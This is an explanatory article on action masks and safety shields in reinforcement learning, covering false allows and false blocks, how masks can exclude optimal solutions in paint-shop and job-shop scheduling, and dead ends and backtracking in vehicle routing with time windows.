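# Wrong action masks: how hard feasibility filters fail, and how to check them

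## What an action mask does and the two ways it can be wrong

An action mask is a hard filter that removes some of an AI agent's options before it acts. Programs that play complicated games use masks to follow the rules, and researchers have tried them on drones, robots and cars to rule out moves that could do harm. A safety shield is a mask that software computes from a model of the environment and a formal safety requirement. The agent can use any learning or planning method, because the mask stops forbidden actions from reaching the environment. Someone still has to decide which actions to forbid, and that decision can be wrong.

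Most work on masks comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. Its basic terms can be explained with an example from *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025), in which a delivery drone moves on a grid. The state is the cell the drone occupies, and the actions are to fly north, east, south or west. After each move, the environment returns a new state and a reward, a number that is positive for reaching the target, negative for a collision and slightly negative for every step. The return is the sum of the rewards over the whole flight, usually with later rewards counting for a little less. A policy is a rule that gives each action a probability in each state. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected return.

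### From scores to a masked choice

The mask is one more function, m(s,a). It equals 1 if the agent may choose action a in state s and 0 if it may not. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, show its effect on a policy with four actions. A neural network gives each action a score of 1.0. The usual way to turn scores into probabilities, called softmax, raises the number e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so four equal scores give probabilities of 0.25 each. Now suppose that the third action is invalid. The program overwrites its score with a huge negative number, such as −100,000,000, and repeats the calculation. The result is 0.33, 0.33, 0 and 0.33. If l(s,a) is the score, the general rule is

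masked probability of a in s = m(s,a) · exp(l(s,a)) / Σ m(s,b) · exp(l(s,b))

where the sum runs over all actions b. The permitted actions keep their proportions to one another and share out whatever the forbidden ones had. If the four actions are the drone's four directions, south has gone from the menu, and the network need not have learned anything about the building that stands there. (Masking also sets the learning signal for the removed action's score to zero, which has consequences of its own.)

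The arithmetic fails when the mask forbids all four actions. The program overwrites all four scores with the same huge negative number, and softmax turns these equal scores into 0.25 each, as before. The agent can then pick any of the forbidden actions. A system therefore needs a fallback, a rule for what to do when the mask permits nothing or blocks the agent's choice. Könighofer and colleagues suggest a fixed action, such as braking or landing, or the safest action available.

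A filter can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of permitted actions to choose from, like the zeros and ones above. A post-shield lets the agent choose first and replaces the choice if it is forbidden. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) proposed both for reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, calling them preemptive and post-posed shielding. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define both using a risk threshold and the risk of each action, which is the probability of later harm if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as it can. Their pre-shield returns every action whose risk is at or below the threshold. Their post-shield allows the agent's action if it meets the same test, and otherwise uses the designer's fallback to pick a replacement.

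A pre-shield needs a learning algorithm that accepts a mask as input, while an engineer can add a post-shield to a finished agent whose policy no longer changes. Errors are also easier to find with a post-shield, because its replacements appear in a log as differences between the action the agent chose and the action it took. A pre-shield removes forbidden actions before the agent chooses, so they leave no record unless someone logs the scores before masking.

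### False allows and false blocks

The feasible set is the set of actions that a mask should permit in a given state. A mask can be wrong in two ways. A false allow is an invalid or unsafe action that the mask permits, and a false block is a valid and safe action that it forbids.

| | Action belongs to the feasible set | Action does not belong to it |
|---|---|---|
| Mask permits it, m(s,a) = 1 | correct | false allow |
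| Mask forbids it, m(s,a) = 0 | false block | correct |

Neither error rate is very useful without the other, because a mask can avoid all false allows by forbidding every action, or all false blocks by permitting every action. False blocks are also harder to notice. When a false allow goes badly, it ends in a crash or an error message, but after a false block the agent never takes the action, so nobody sees where it would have led.

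Whether a particular zero is an error depends on what the mask is for. Masks are used to encode three different things: what the rules make possible, what is safe, and what the designer thinks is wise. In the computer game Dota 2, which has 1,837,080 actions in total by the count Huang and Ontañón cite, the rules prevent a player without enough gold from buying an item. The game's code determines which actions are possible, so a mask read from that code (an oracle mask) counts as correct. A safety mask forbids possible actions, such as flying into a building, because of their consequences, and someone has to decide which consequences count and how much risk of them is acceptable. A mask can also encode the designer's knowledge of the task. Könighofer and colleagues list this as a benefit of shields, since the agent then does not need to learn what the expert already knows.

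Alshiekh and colleagues give an example of a filter that enforces both safety and prudence. A water tank holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. Its inflow valve must also keep each setting for at least three seconds, to limit wear. Water may come in at 2 litres a second while none goes out, so opening the valve for three seconds can add 6 litres, and the shield forbids opening it when the tank holds more than 93. Without the wear rule, the shield would only have to allow for one second of inflow, and the limit would be 97. Between 93 and 97 litres, the shield therefore forbids an action that need not cause an overflow. An auditor who read the whole mask as a safety rule would count those entries as false blocks, even though they serve the purpose of limiting wear on the valve.

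### What a filter offers over a penalty

An alternative to a mask is to let the agent try invalid actions and penalize it for them. Huang and Ontañón compared the two in µRTS, a simplified strategy game, on the task of harvesting resources. Each order has to name a unit, and usually only two units on the map were valid choices. A random pick finds one of them with probability 0.125 on a 4×4 map and 0.0034 on a 24×24 map. With a mask, the agents reached an average return of 40 on all four map sizes tried, and they solved the task after roughly 9% to 18% of the training time. Without a mask, the agents were trained with either no penalty or a penalty of 0.01, 0.1 or 1 per invalid action. The best of these settings also reached 40 on the smallest map, but none averaged more than 1 on any larger map. With the heaviest penalty, the agents on the smallest map stopped giving orders to invalid units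 altogether, but they harvested nothing.

Penalties have a second weakness, which matters more for safety. Someone has to choose the size of the penalty, and an agent that maximises return will take the bad action whenever the gain is larger. Könighofer and colleagues point out that even after training, when the agent acts on its best knowledge, a penalty doesn't guarantee that it will never choose an unsafe action. In their drone demonstration, a second drone was modelled as actively trying to collide. The unshielded agent eventually learned from its collisions to avoid them, and it earned a similar reward to the shielded agent. The shielded agent never collided, during training or afterwards, and learned the delivery task in a fraction of the time.

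In *Confessions of a Masked MDP*, Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy (2026) object to penalties on more theoretical grounds. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical form of the states, actions and rewards above.) In their setting, whether an action is permissible is fixed and can be learned from one attempt, while reward is noisy and takes many samples to estimate. A penalty makes permissibility part of the reward, so the agent keeps estimating something it could have known after one try. They call this approach "fundamentally flawed" as a way of learning. Their objection seems right for rules and fixed constraints, but it is weaker where harm depends on chance, as with wind, because one safe flight past a building does not establish whether the route is safe.

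The µRTS result is good evidence for masks whose entries come from the rules of a game, but weaker evidence for safety masks. The designer of a safety mask has no such rules to work from, and a filter enforces a wrong entry just as strictly as a right one.

### The "if" in a guarantee

To write a mask, the designer must specify what the agent may do in every state it can reach. This is often easier than writing a reward, which requires specifying what the agent should pursue, but it is still a specification. Pranger and Könighofer's software library, TempestPy, computes shields automatically, but the user still supplies the model of the environment, the safety property, the risk threshold and the function that translates the agent's observations into states of the model. Their sample code uses the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state within 15 steps and a threshold of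 0.05, and both numbers are matters of human judgement.

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson worked out the logic of this situation in the 1990s as part of requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that deals with what a system is supposed to achieve. Their fullest account, "Four dark corners of requirements engineering" (1997), separates three kinds of statement, which the University of Waterloo's *Terminology* page summarizes. A requirement expresses what the customer wants to be true. Domain knowledge describes the environment as it is, without the machine or in spite of it. A specification is something that a machine can implement directly and that supports the requirement.

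Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, writes the relation between them as

E, S ⊢ R

One can deduce the requirement R from the properties of the environment E and the specification S. Jackson adds that a specification must ultimately reduce to statements of two forms, one of which is "whenever c is true do not permit e to occur". If c describes a state and e is an action, this statement is a mask. A mask or shield therefore guarantees that the requirement holds if the model of the world is right and the filter follows it. The conclusion can be false even if the deduction is valid, because the deduction assumes E without testing it.

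*Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) works through the example of a turnstile at the entrance to a zoo. The customer has two requirements: nobody should enter without paying, and anybody who has paid should be able to enter. A breach of the first is a false allow, and a breach of the second is a false block. The controlling computer can detect coins and pushes on the barrier but not entries, and it can lock or unlock the barrier. Once a visitor has pushed the barrier to its halfway point, the entry will follow whatever the computer does, so the computer has to lock the barrier before the next push. The barrier's hydraulic damping guarantees at least 750 milliseconds between a push and an entry and another 10 before the next push, which gives the computer 760 milliseconds to lock. If the damping wears out and the next visitor can push after 400 milliseconds,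 software that locks after 700 still meets its specification, but people can enter without paying.

Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* discusses a car handbrake that fails in the same way. The controller releases the brake when the engine speeds up, on the assumption that this happens only when the driver presses the accelerator. On a hot day the air conditioning starts, the engine speeds up and the brake comes off. Van Lamsweerde also cites a serious incident in which an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in the rain. A possible cause was the assumption that a plane's wheels turn if and only if it is moving on the runway, which is untrue when the tyres ride on a film of water. Braking logic based on that assumption errs toward a false block, since it can prevent braking when the pilots need it.

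A shield's safety guarantee depends on its model of the environment. Alshiekh and colleagues compute the shield by solving a game between the agent and its environment, and they count any play in which the environment departs from the model as a win for the agent. This is reasonable, because no filter can guard against events that its model excludes, but it means the proof covers only environments that conform to the model. Könighofer and colleagues conclude that if the model wrongly marks a state as unproblematic, the shield will not keep the agent out of it.

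### Where errors enter

For the drone, the places to look are these:

- The requirement can leave something out or ask for too much. A ban on hitting buildings permits flying into a crane. A ban on coming within ten metres of a building may close the only street that leads to the customer.
- The look-ahead can be too short. The grid in the article by Könighofer and colleagues has a cell next to a building where the wind can carry the drone into the wall whether it tries to go north or east. A mask that checks only whether the next cell is empty will let the drone fly in.
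- The safety model, the simplified model of the environment from which software computes a shield, can have its facts wrong. A 5% chance that the wind displaces the drone may be about right in May and far too low in November.
- The state map turns what the agent observes into a state of the safety model, and it can name the wrong state. If the position is off by one cell, the filter applies the correct rules for the cell next door.
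- Training data matter when a model predicts the mask from examples. Flight records from calm days contain few cases in which a narrow gap was dangerous.
- The code can depart from what everyone agreed. If the mask and the policy list the four directions in different orders, the filter may remove west when it should remove south, which is a false block and a false allow in one stroke.

Only the coding mistake is a bug in the ordinary sense. Jackson divides software failures in a similar way. Some, such as the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine accidents, come from fairly straightforward programming errors. In others, the software meets its specification and the results are still disastrous. Testing a mask against its own specification can catch the first kind of failure but never the second.

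The harm from a false allow depends on what the environment does with the invalid action. µRTS discards an invalid order and continues play, so the agent loses only a move. Huang and Ontañón took advantage of this to keep their mask simple, covering only the choice of unit and attack target. Their agents could still pick invalid values for the rest of an order, but they solved the task. In the setting of Reboul and colleagues, an invalid action ends the episode by sending the agent to a "cemetery" state, which it never leaves and where it earns no more reward. The next episode still starts afresh. A real drone that flies into a building may be destroyed, and it may kill someone below. An error rate measured in a game that discards invalid moves is therefore a poor guide to whether the same mask is good enough for a drone flying over a street.

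## Deciding what to forbid, and masks that rule out the best solution

The first decision in building a mask is which actions to remove. Stappert, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research*, describe three grounds for removing an action: it is invalid, another action has been proved to be at least as good, or it is a poor choice according to a heuristic, or rule of thumb. (Operations research is the mathematics of planning problems such as production schedules and stock orders.)

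For an invalid action, the evidence is the rulebook. Removing a move that the environment would reject anyway costs the agent nothing, provided the designer has read the rules correctly. (Such a mask can still permit too much: in vehicle routing, a legal next stop may put a later customer out of reach.)

A proof must show that at least one best plan begins with an action the mask allows. The mask may then remove other equally good actions, because the agent needs only one best plan. In planning problems like these, false blocks matter when they leave no way to reach the best solution. Such proofs usually cover only some states, and the mask permits every action in the rest.

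The only evidence for a heuristic is how well it has worked before. If h(s) is the quantity a stock-ordering heuristic would order in state s, the mask can permit only orders a with |h(s) − a| ≤ M, where M is the largest deviation allowed. If M is zero, the agent can order only what the heuristic would.

### Four masks in a paint shop

All three grounds appear in a problem from car manufacturing. Cars reach the paint shop in a random order of colours, and every change of colour uses up time and paint. The factory can rearrange the cars using a buffer of parallel lanes, but cars leave each lane in the order they entered it. At each step the controller either stores the next arriving car in a lane or retrieves the front car of a lane.

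Stappert, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Solving the Paint Shop Problem with Flexible Management of Multi-Lane Buffers*, trained agents on this task with up to four masks:

- The invalid-action mask forbids storing in a full lane and retrieving from an empty one.
- Greedy retrieval applies when the front car of some lane has the colour now in use. The agent must then retrieve such a car, which they prove is optimal.
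- Fast track applies when the next arriving car has the current colour and a lane is empty. The agent must store the car there, ready to retrieve at once. This follows from the same proof.
- Greedy storage applies when the last car in a lane matches the arriving one. The agent must store the new car behind it. They consider this reasonable but could not prove it optimal, so it applies only when the two proven rules do not.

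The 170 test problems each had 100 cars, with 5, 10 or 15 colours and buffers from two lanes of two places up to eight lanes of eight. Each agent trained for 10 million steps, then spent five minutes per problem sampling solutions and kept the best. For the ten-colour problems, the table gives the percentage of extra colour changes relative to the best solution any method in the study found.

| Masks in use | 2×2 buffer | 4×4 | 6×6 | 8×8 |
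|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 | 25.6 | 57.2 | 107.8 |
| Invalid actions | 6.7 | 33.1 | 56.6 | 108.8 |
| Invalid actions, greedy retrieval | 7.9 | 16.6 | 43.1 | 99.3 |
| Invalid actions, greedy retrieval, fast track | 5.7 | 9.0 | 42.6 | 79.3 |
| All four | 4.7 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 13.8 |

On the larger buffers, the biggest gain came from greedy storage, the only rule without a proof, though a hand-written heuristic with a tuned fill level beat every agent on the 8×8 buffers, at 2.6%. On the 2×2 buffers, the agent without any mask did better than the agent with all four masks, and the same happened with 5 and 15 colours. Some of this difference must come from training rather than from masks excluding the best solutions, because the agent with only the invalid-action mask also did worse than the unmasked one, and that mask excludes no solution.

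The proof for greedy retrieval considers only one objective, the number of colour changes, and the model lets a car stay in the buffer indefinitely. If the factory gave each car a deadline, retrieving every matching car first might delay another car that was due, and the proof would no longer justify the mask.

A mask can also differ from the rule that was proved if the rule is written incorrectly as a formula. In words, the fast-track rule applies when a lane is empty, but the formula in both papers tests whether the lane's entry position is free, which is true of any lane that is not full. Taken literally, the formula can force the agent to store a red car behind a blue one and forbid it to retrieve anything, in states that the proof does not cover. The error may exist only in print, but a programmer who copied the formula would have a mask that has false blocks but seems to be backed by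 a theorem.

Many earlier studies of this problem had imposed a much larger restriction without calling it a mask. They filled the buffer completely, then emptied it completely, and repeated. Stappert and colleagues illustrate the effect with a 2×2 buffer and eight cars, which arrive as one white, three black, one white, three black. A free controller parks the first white car in one lane, runs three black cars through the other, parks the second white car behind the first, runs the last three black cars through, and then releases both white ones, for a total of one colour change. A controller that must fill all four places first always ends up with a black car stuck behind a white one, and needs more than one change. Stappert and colleagues also prove that for any number n, some sequence of cars forces the restricted controller to make at least n more colour changes than the free one.

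### A machine that may not wait

A smaller restriction can do the same kind of damage. In job-shop scheduling, each job consists of operations that must run in a fixed order on particular machines, each machine handles one operation at a time, and the aim is to finish everything as early as possible. Ariño Fernández (2025), in *Solving the Job Shop Scheduling Problem with Graph Neural Networks*, gives this example:

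| | First operation | Second operation | Third operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | machine 1, 3 hours | machine 2, 1 hour | machine 3, 3 hours |
| Job 2 | machine 3, 2 hours | machine 2, 5 hours | none |

Suppose a mask forbids a machine from standing idle while a job is ready for it. At hour 0, job 1 starts on machine 1 and job 2 starts on machine 3. At hour 2, job 2 is ready for machine 2, which is free, so machine 2 must start it and is busy until hour 7. Job 1 is ready for machine 2 at hour 3 and waits four hours. It then runs there until hour 8 and on machine 3 until hour 11.

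If machine 2 waits from hour 2 to hour 3, it can run job 1 first, until hour 4. Job 1 then runs on machine 3 until hour 7, while job 2 runs on machine 2 from hour 4 to hour 9. Everything is done at hour 9. No schedule can finish earlier, because the only real choice is which job goes first on machine 2.

Training can't recover those two hours. Under the mask, no machine ever has more than one operation to choose from, so every policy finishes at hour 11. The training curve would look fine, since the agent earns the highest return the mask permits.

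In a non-delay schedule, no machine stands idle while an operation is ready for it. Non-delay schedules belong to a larger class, the active schedules, in which no operation could start earlier without delaying another. The textbook *Elements of Scheduling* (2020) states that the active schedules always include an optimal one, but the non-delay schedules may not. A mask that removes only schedules outside the active class is therefore guaranteed to keep an optimal schedule. Forbidding machines to wait when work is ready is a heuristic, because it can remove every optimal schedule.

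Early learned schedulers took this heuristic from dispatching rules, the priority rules that factories use to pick the next operation when a machine becomes free. Park, Chun and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to schedule job-shop problems*, let their agent skip a turn only when no operation was eligible. Their program also called the agent only when a machine had at least two operations ready. That never happens in the two-job example, so the program would produce the 11-hour schedule without calling the agent.

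*Learning to Dispatch for Job Shop Scheduling via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2020) describes an early system without this limit, although Ariño Fernández counts it among those that could produce only non-delay schedules. An operation becomes eligible once the one before it has a place in the schedule, even if that one has not yet run, and the program then puts the new operation into the earliest gap that fits. An agent could therefore get the 9-hour schedule by placing all of job 1 first and then job 2. However, as Ariño Fernández notes, later choices can shift the start times of operations already placed, so a factory cannot carry out the schedule while the agent is still building it.

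Waiting can also let an operation finish sooner when more than one machine can do it. *Solving Integrated Process Planning and Scheduling Problem via Graph Neural Network* (2024) gives an example in which one machine needs three hours for an operation and another needs one, but the slow machine is free an hour sooner. The operation finishes at hour 4 if it starts on the slow machine as soon as that machine is free, and at hour 3 if it waits for the fast one.

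### Adding a "wait" action, then restricting it

The direct repair is to make waiting an action. Tassel, Gebser and Schekotihin (2021), in *A Reinforcement Learning Environment For Job-Shop Scheduling*, gave their agent one action for each job plus a "No-Op", which moves time forward without starting anything. They then found that an agent left to itself tends to give the action up. Careless waiting makes most schedules worse, so training drives its probability towards zero before the agent has learned when it helps. To keep waiting usable, they restricted it by hand:

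- If the agent waits, the jobs it passed over stay forbidden on that machine until a new job has gone first.
- The agent may wait only if a new job will reach the machine sooner than the shortest job now available could finish.
- The new job must not be on its last operation.
- The agent may not wait if four or more machines have work ready, or if five or more jobs are ready.

In the two-job example, these rules permit the right choice. At hour 2, the only job ready needs five hours, while the other job arrives in one hour and still has an operation to come.

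The first two restrictions rest on the sound argument that a machine may as well do a job if it would otherwise stand idle long enough to finish it. No such argument supports the limits of four machines and five jobs, which Tassel and colleagues describe as preventing "almost certainly bad" uses of waiting.

The ban on waiting for a job's last operation comes from another of their rules, non-final prioritization. When two jobs need the same machine and only one is on its last operation, the mask forbids starting that job because they consider it "always better" to start the one with more to do. This is correct with two jobs, but a third can make it wrong. Suppose job A needs the machine for 4 hours and is then complete. Job B needs it for 10 hours and then another machine for 1. Job C arrives at hour 4 and needs the machine for 1 hour, then a different machine for 11. The best order is A,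 C, B, which finishes everything at hour 16. The rule makes this order impossible by forbidding A at the start, because B has more to do. The agent can start B, which delays C and finishes everything at hour 22, or wait for C and run B and A afterwards, which finishes everything at hour 19.

So the repair removed one false block but added several rules that could each cause new ones. On ten standard problems with 30 jobs and 20 machines, the agent's schedules averaged 2203 time units, compared with 2058 for OR-Tools, a leading conventional solver, and 1948 for the best schedules on record. The 13% gap to the record could come from the mask, the learning, or both. Longer training did not close it. Tassel and colleagues attribute this to the learning algorithm getting stuck, but a mask that excluded the better schedules would produce much the same results.

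### What a restrictive mask buys

There is a good case for masks that forbid more than the rules require, partly because they can speed up learning. In a smaller paint-shop experiment by Stappert and colleagues, with ten colours and a 4×4 buffer, the agent without a mask took 500,000 steps to earn any positive reward. With the invalid-action mask, it earned positive reward from the first episode, and each further mask raised the starting reward.

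A mask can also let an agent learn a task it otherwise fails to learn. In the same study, an agent manages a company's peak electricity load by switching off the air conditioning for 15 minutes at a time, at most three times a day. It succeeds if the load stays below 1.24 in every period when the air conditioning is on, and it finds out only at the end of the day. After a million training steps without a mask, it succeeded on none of 100 test days. With a mask that permitted switching off only when the forecast load was at least 1.20, it succeeded on all 100 days when forecasts were perfect, and on 61 when the forecast error had a standard deviation of 0.20. Errors of that size cause false blocks, because when the true load is 1.30, the forecast falls below 1.20 about 31% of the time. This mask was still the best of the seven settings tested.

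Filters also help simple dispatching rules. Ariño Fernández tested several filters with basic rules on a set of standard job-shop problems. One filter removed only operations that could not start before another could finish on the same machine, which keeps every active schedule. It improved the results by 37% over no filter. Another allowed only operations that could start immediately, the restriction that loses two hours in the example above, and it improved the results by 54%. Such crude rules waste so much time on bad waits that they do better with no waiting at all. Ariño Fernández suggests that a good learned scheduler may gain less because it can learn when waiting is a mistake.

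Stappert and colleagues add that managers may trust a system more if they can add their own knowledge to it. That seems plausible, but the experiments did not measure trust, and managers' knowledge may be correct only under some conditions. The team tested two masks built on a standard stock-ordering heuristic, which approaches the optimum as lost sales become very expensive. When a lost sale cost four times as much as holding an item in stock, the better mask lowered average costs by about 5%. When a lost sale cost the same as holding an item, both masks raised average costs, by about 4% when delivery times were fixed and by 9% and 16% when they were random.

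### Measuring the price of a mask

Most of these studies compare trained agents with and without a mask, which mixes two effects, because the mask changes both which solutions are available and how well the agent learns to find them. Even a sound mask can lead a rule that ranks actions badly to make a worse choice. Ariño Fernández describes a dispatching rule that ranks three operations A, B, C from best to worst, when the true order is C, A, B. A filter correctly removes A because C is better, and the rule then picks B, the worst of the three.

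An exact solver separates the two effects. The designer takes problems small enough to solve completely and finds the best solution twice, once under the rules of the problem alone and once with the mask's prohibitions added as constraints. No agent is involved, so any difference is the price of the mask. In the two-job example the answers are 9 and 11 hours, a price of 22%. For non-final prioritization in the three-job case they are 16 and 19. A single difference of this kind proves that the mask can exclude the best solution. (How often a finished mask blocks good actions is a further question.)

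Finding no difference proves less than finding one. Problems may also have to be very small to be solved to optimality. After ten hours per problem, the commercial solver Gurobi had not done so for any of the 100-car paint-shop problems, even with a 2×2 buffer. Its solutions were still better than those of the agent with all four masks, which had 5% to 12% more colour changes than the best known, but here too the gap could come from the mask or the learning. Shorter sequences could be solved to optimality, and eight cars were enough to reveal the flaw in the fill-then-empty rule.

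Some prohibitions never apply on small problems. The ban on waiting when four machines have work ready does nothing in a shop with three machines, so a test there would not reveal any harm it does in a shop with twenty. The designer has to scale such thresholds down with the problem, and should also vary the costs, since the stock-ordering masks would look harmless if tested only with expensive lost sales.

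A mask can be worth keeping even if it rules out the best solution. Suppose that, on problems a solver can check, the best solution the mask allows is 2% worse than the true optimum, but the agent does 20% worse without the mask. The mask is then worth keeping for that agent. It may not be for a better agent, because the mask would hold that agent to the same limit.

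## Actions that are permitted now but lead to a dead end

A dead end is a state from which every continuation breaks a constraint. Deadlines can lead to one even when the mask permits every step along the way. For example, a delivery van can make a stop that breaks no rule and then be unable to reach another customer in time. In a job shop without deadlines, a bad choice only delays the work, because the machines can always finish whatever is left.

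*Learning to Handle Complex Constraints for Vehicle Routing Problems* (Bi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a van that leaves a depot, v0, visits three customers once each and returns. Each location has a time window, and a van that arrives early waits for it to open. Suppose every leg takes 1.5 hours.

| Location | Window (hours) | Arrival if the order is v1, v2, v3 | Arrival if the order is v1, v3, v2 |
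|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | 1 to 4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| v2 | 2 to 4 | 3 | 4.5 (late) |
| v3 | 2 to 6 | 4.5 | 3 |
| v0 (return) | 0 to 7 | 6 | 6 |

The usual mask forbids customers the van has already visited and those it would reach after their window closes. When the van is at v1, the mask permits both v2 and v3, since the van would reach either in time, at hour 3. If the van goes to v3, only v2 is left, and it would arrive there half an hour late. The mask therefore forbids v2, which leaves no permitted action, and the system needs its fallback.

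Every entry in this mask is correct if only the next stop is considered. The failure appears in the log at v3, where the mask blocked the last remaining customer, but the mistake was permitting the move to v3. If an action counts as feasible only when a valid route can still follow it, permitting that move was a false allow.

### Closure

The mask in the example lacks closure. A mask has this property if every unfinished state that the agent can reach through permitted actions has at least one permitted action of its own:

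for every such state s, m(s,a) = 1 for some action a

Besides having closure, a mask must forbid any action that directly breaks a constraint, since even a mask that permits everything has closure. If a mask meets both conditions, the agent can't break a constraint or get stuck, whatever policy it follows. Without closure, a mask may still work well with a careful policy, but the result then depends on the policy as well as the mask.

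*LMask* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2025) explains why simpler routing problems don't have this difficulty. A van with limited capacity always has a valid move because it can return to the depot, whereas no move lets a late van recover lost time. Bi and colleagues (2024) add that time windows are less of a problem with several vans, because another van can leave the depot at hour 0 and serve the customers the first one missed.

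A designer can therefore sometimes obtain closure by adding a way out instead of looking further ahead. The way out has to exist, though. If the company owns one van, a mask that counts on a second will lead the first into dead ends. (Shields obtain closure differently, by using a model of the environment to work out which states are dead ends.)

### Why an exact mask is hard to compute

An exact mask for the van would permit a customer only if the van could then visit the remaining customers in some order that meets every deadline. Computing this mask is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case.

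The exact mask is hard to compute even at the first step of the route. At the depot, it permits at least one customer if and only if the whole problem has a valid route, so computing it means deciding whether a valid route exists. The solver would have to do similar work at every later step. Fifty customers can be put in about 3 × 10^64 orders. Good algorithms avoid trying them all, but none is known to be fast in every case.

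Exact checks get easier towards the end of the route, since three remaining customers have only six possible orders, but they are least useful there. Bi and colleagues found that the first missed deadline usually came within the first few stops, when most of the route was still undecided.

Trucks that carry several loads at once pose a similar problem, according to *Deep Learning--Accelerated Multi-Start Large Neighborhood Search for Real-time Freight Bundling* (2025). The mask should permit a pickup only if the truck can still deliver that load and all the others on board, and reach its end point, within the route's length limit. Checking this means solving an NP-hard problem for each candidate pickup at each step, so the paper proposes screening candidates with lower bounds on the distance that are quick to compute.

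A true lower bound is never longer than the shortest remaining route. A mask that blocks a pickup only when the bound exceeds the limit therefore has no false blocks, but it can have false allows. For example, with a limit of 500 km, a bound of 480 km and a shortest route of 520 km, the mask permits a pickup that leads to a dead end.

### Looking one stop further

In 2024, Bi and colleagues proposed an approximate check called preventative infeasibility masking. For each candidate, the program calculates when the van could leave if it went there next, then checks whether the van could drive straight from there to each of the other remaining customers in time. If it would be late for any of them, the mask forbids the candidate.

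This check gives the right answer at v1 in the example. If the van went to v3 first, it would reach v2 at 4.5, which is too late, so the mask forbids v3. If it went to v2 first, it would reach v3 at 4.5, well before hour 6, so the mask permits v2. The check also creates no false blocks as long as no detour is quicker than the direct road, because a van that would be late by the direct road would be late by any other route.

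But the same check fails at the depot. If the van goes to v3 first, it arrives at 1.5, waits until 2 and could reach either v1 or v2 at 3.5. Either arrival would be in time, so the mask permits v3. Whichever of the two the van visits first, though, it would reach the other at 5, an hour after closing. The check misses this because it tests the other customers one at a time.

A deeper check would find this dead end, but computing time rises steeply. In tests on 10,000 hard problems with 100 stops, looking one more stop ahead reduced the share of unsolved problems from 16.27% to 12.88% and increased the computing time from 48 seconds to 35 minutes. Narrow time windows made the problems hard, but the windows were drawn around the arrival times of a random tour, so each problem had at least one valid route.

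These tests used POMO, a neural network that builds a route one stop at a time. It was trained with both the mask and penalties for lateness, and it came to depend on the mask. On medium problems with 50 stops, 4.53% of its routes were invalid with the mask on and 76.92% with it off. For a solver trained with penalties alone, 14.92% of routes were invalid.

To save training time, Bi and colleagues also trained a second part of the network to predict the result of the check. With 100 stops, this made training 5.8 times faster, and the share of unsolved hard problems fell to 6.48%. With 50 stops, the share was slightly higher than with the computed check, at 3.07% against 2.67%.

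Unlike the computed check, a predictor can wrongly block permitted stops. On hard problems, forbidden stops could outnumber permitted ones by 20 to 1 in the training data. Without a correction for this imbalance, the predictor could block every permitted stop, and the solver then found no valid routes. The team therefore kept the version of the predictor that was most accurate on permitted stops.

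### When the time windows change

Bi, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Efficient Constraint Handling in Neural Solvers for Routing Problems*, tested how well preventative masking works when the test problems differ from the training problems. Their problems had 100 stops and either loose windows or tight ones about half as wide. A solver trained and tested on tight windows failed on 4.62% of problems, while one trained on loose windows and tested on tight ones failed on 31.37%.

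The program computes the mask afresh from the windows of each problem, so the mask was not out of date. Instead, the policy had become worse at choosing among the permitted stops. With a closed mask, both figures would have been zero, because no permitted choice could have led to a dead end. The rise to 31.37% therefore shows how much the solver had relied on its policy to avoid dead ends that the mask did not rule out.

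This also suggests an easy test for closure. The designer can run a random policy, restricted to the permitted actions, on problems with a known solution. Each time the policy gets stuck, the mask has failed to exclude a dead end. A trained policy could avoid the same dead ends, leaving them undetected, as long as the test problems resemble its training data.

### Backing out of a dead end

LMask starts with an approximate mask, usually the one-stop check described above, which sometimes permits choices that lead to a dead end. The program builds the route as before. If the mask permits no next stop, the program goes back one stop, removes the choice it made there from the mask's permitted list, and chooses again.

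In the example, suppose the solver picks v3 first. The check then forbids both v1 and v2, because visiting either one next would make the other late. The program returns to the depot and removes v3 from the list. Either remaining choice can lead to a valid route. If the solver picks v1, the check forbids v3, so the solver goes to v2 next.

Li and colleagues proved that if a program can backtrack as often as it needs to, every route it produces is valid and every valid route remains possible. This holds if a valid route exists and the initial mask permits every stop from which a valid route can continue. Backtracking can remove an action that the mask wrongly permitted, but it never restores one that the mask wrongly forbade, so designers who plan to use it should start with a mask that errs toward permitting too much.

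In practice, the number of backward steps has a limit. The tests on hard problems allowed 200 for 50 stops and 300 for 100 stops. If the program gets stuck again after using them all, it permits every unvisited customer so that it can finish the route, even if some deliveries are late. This effectively switches off the deadline mask, and the proof no longer applies.

The limit rarely mattered in the tests with time windows. LMask found a valid route for every hard problem with 50 or 100 stops, while preventative masking failed on 2.85% of the 50-stop problems and 16.68% of the 100-stop problems. LMask also solved every problem when the windows were narrower or wider than in training. Much of this success was due to the trained policy, because a program that backtracked but chose stops at random, with a preference for early deadlines, failed on 99.82% of the hard 50-stop problems.

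The amount of backtracking needed to undo a mistake depends on where in the route it occurs. Li and colleagues show this with two small shipping problems, in which a vessel takes on cargo at each of 19 ports and each port limits the load the vessel may carry when it leaves. In one case, the solver made a wrong choice at step 14 and recovered within 100 backward steps. In the other, the approximate mask differed from the exact one by only one port at each step, but the solver chose that port at step 9. It failed to find a valid route with a limit of 10,000 backward steps and found one when the limit was raised to 11,000.

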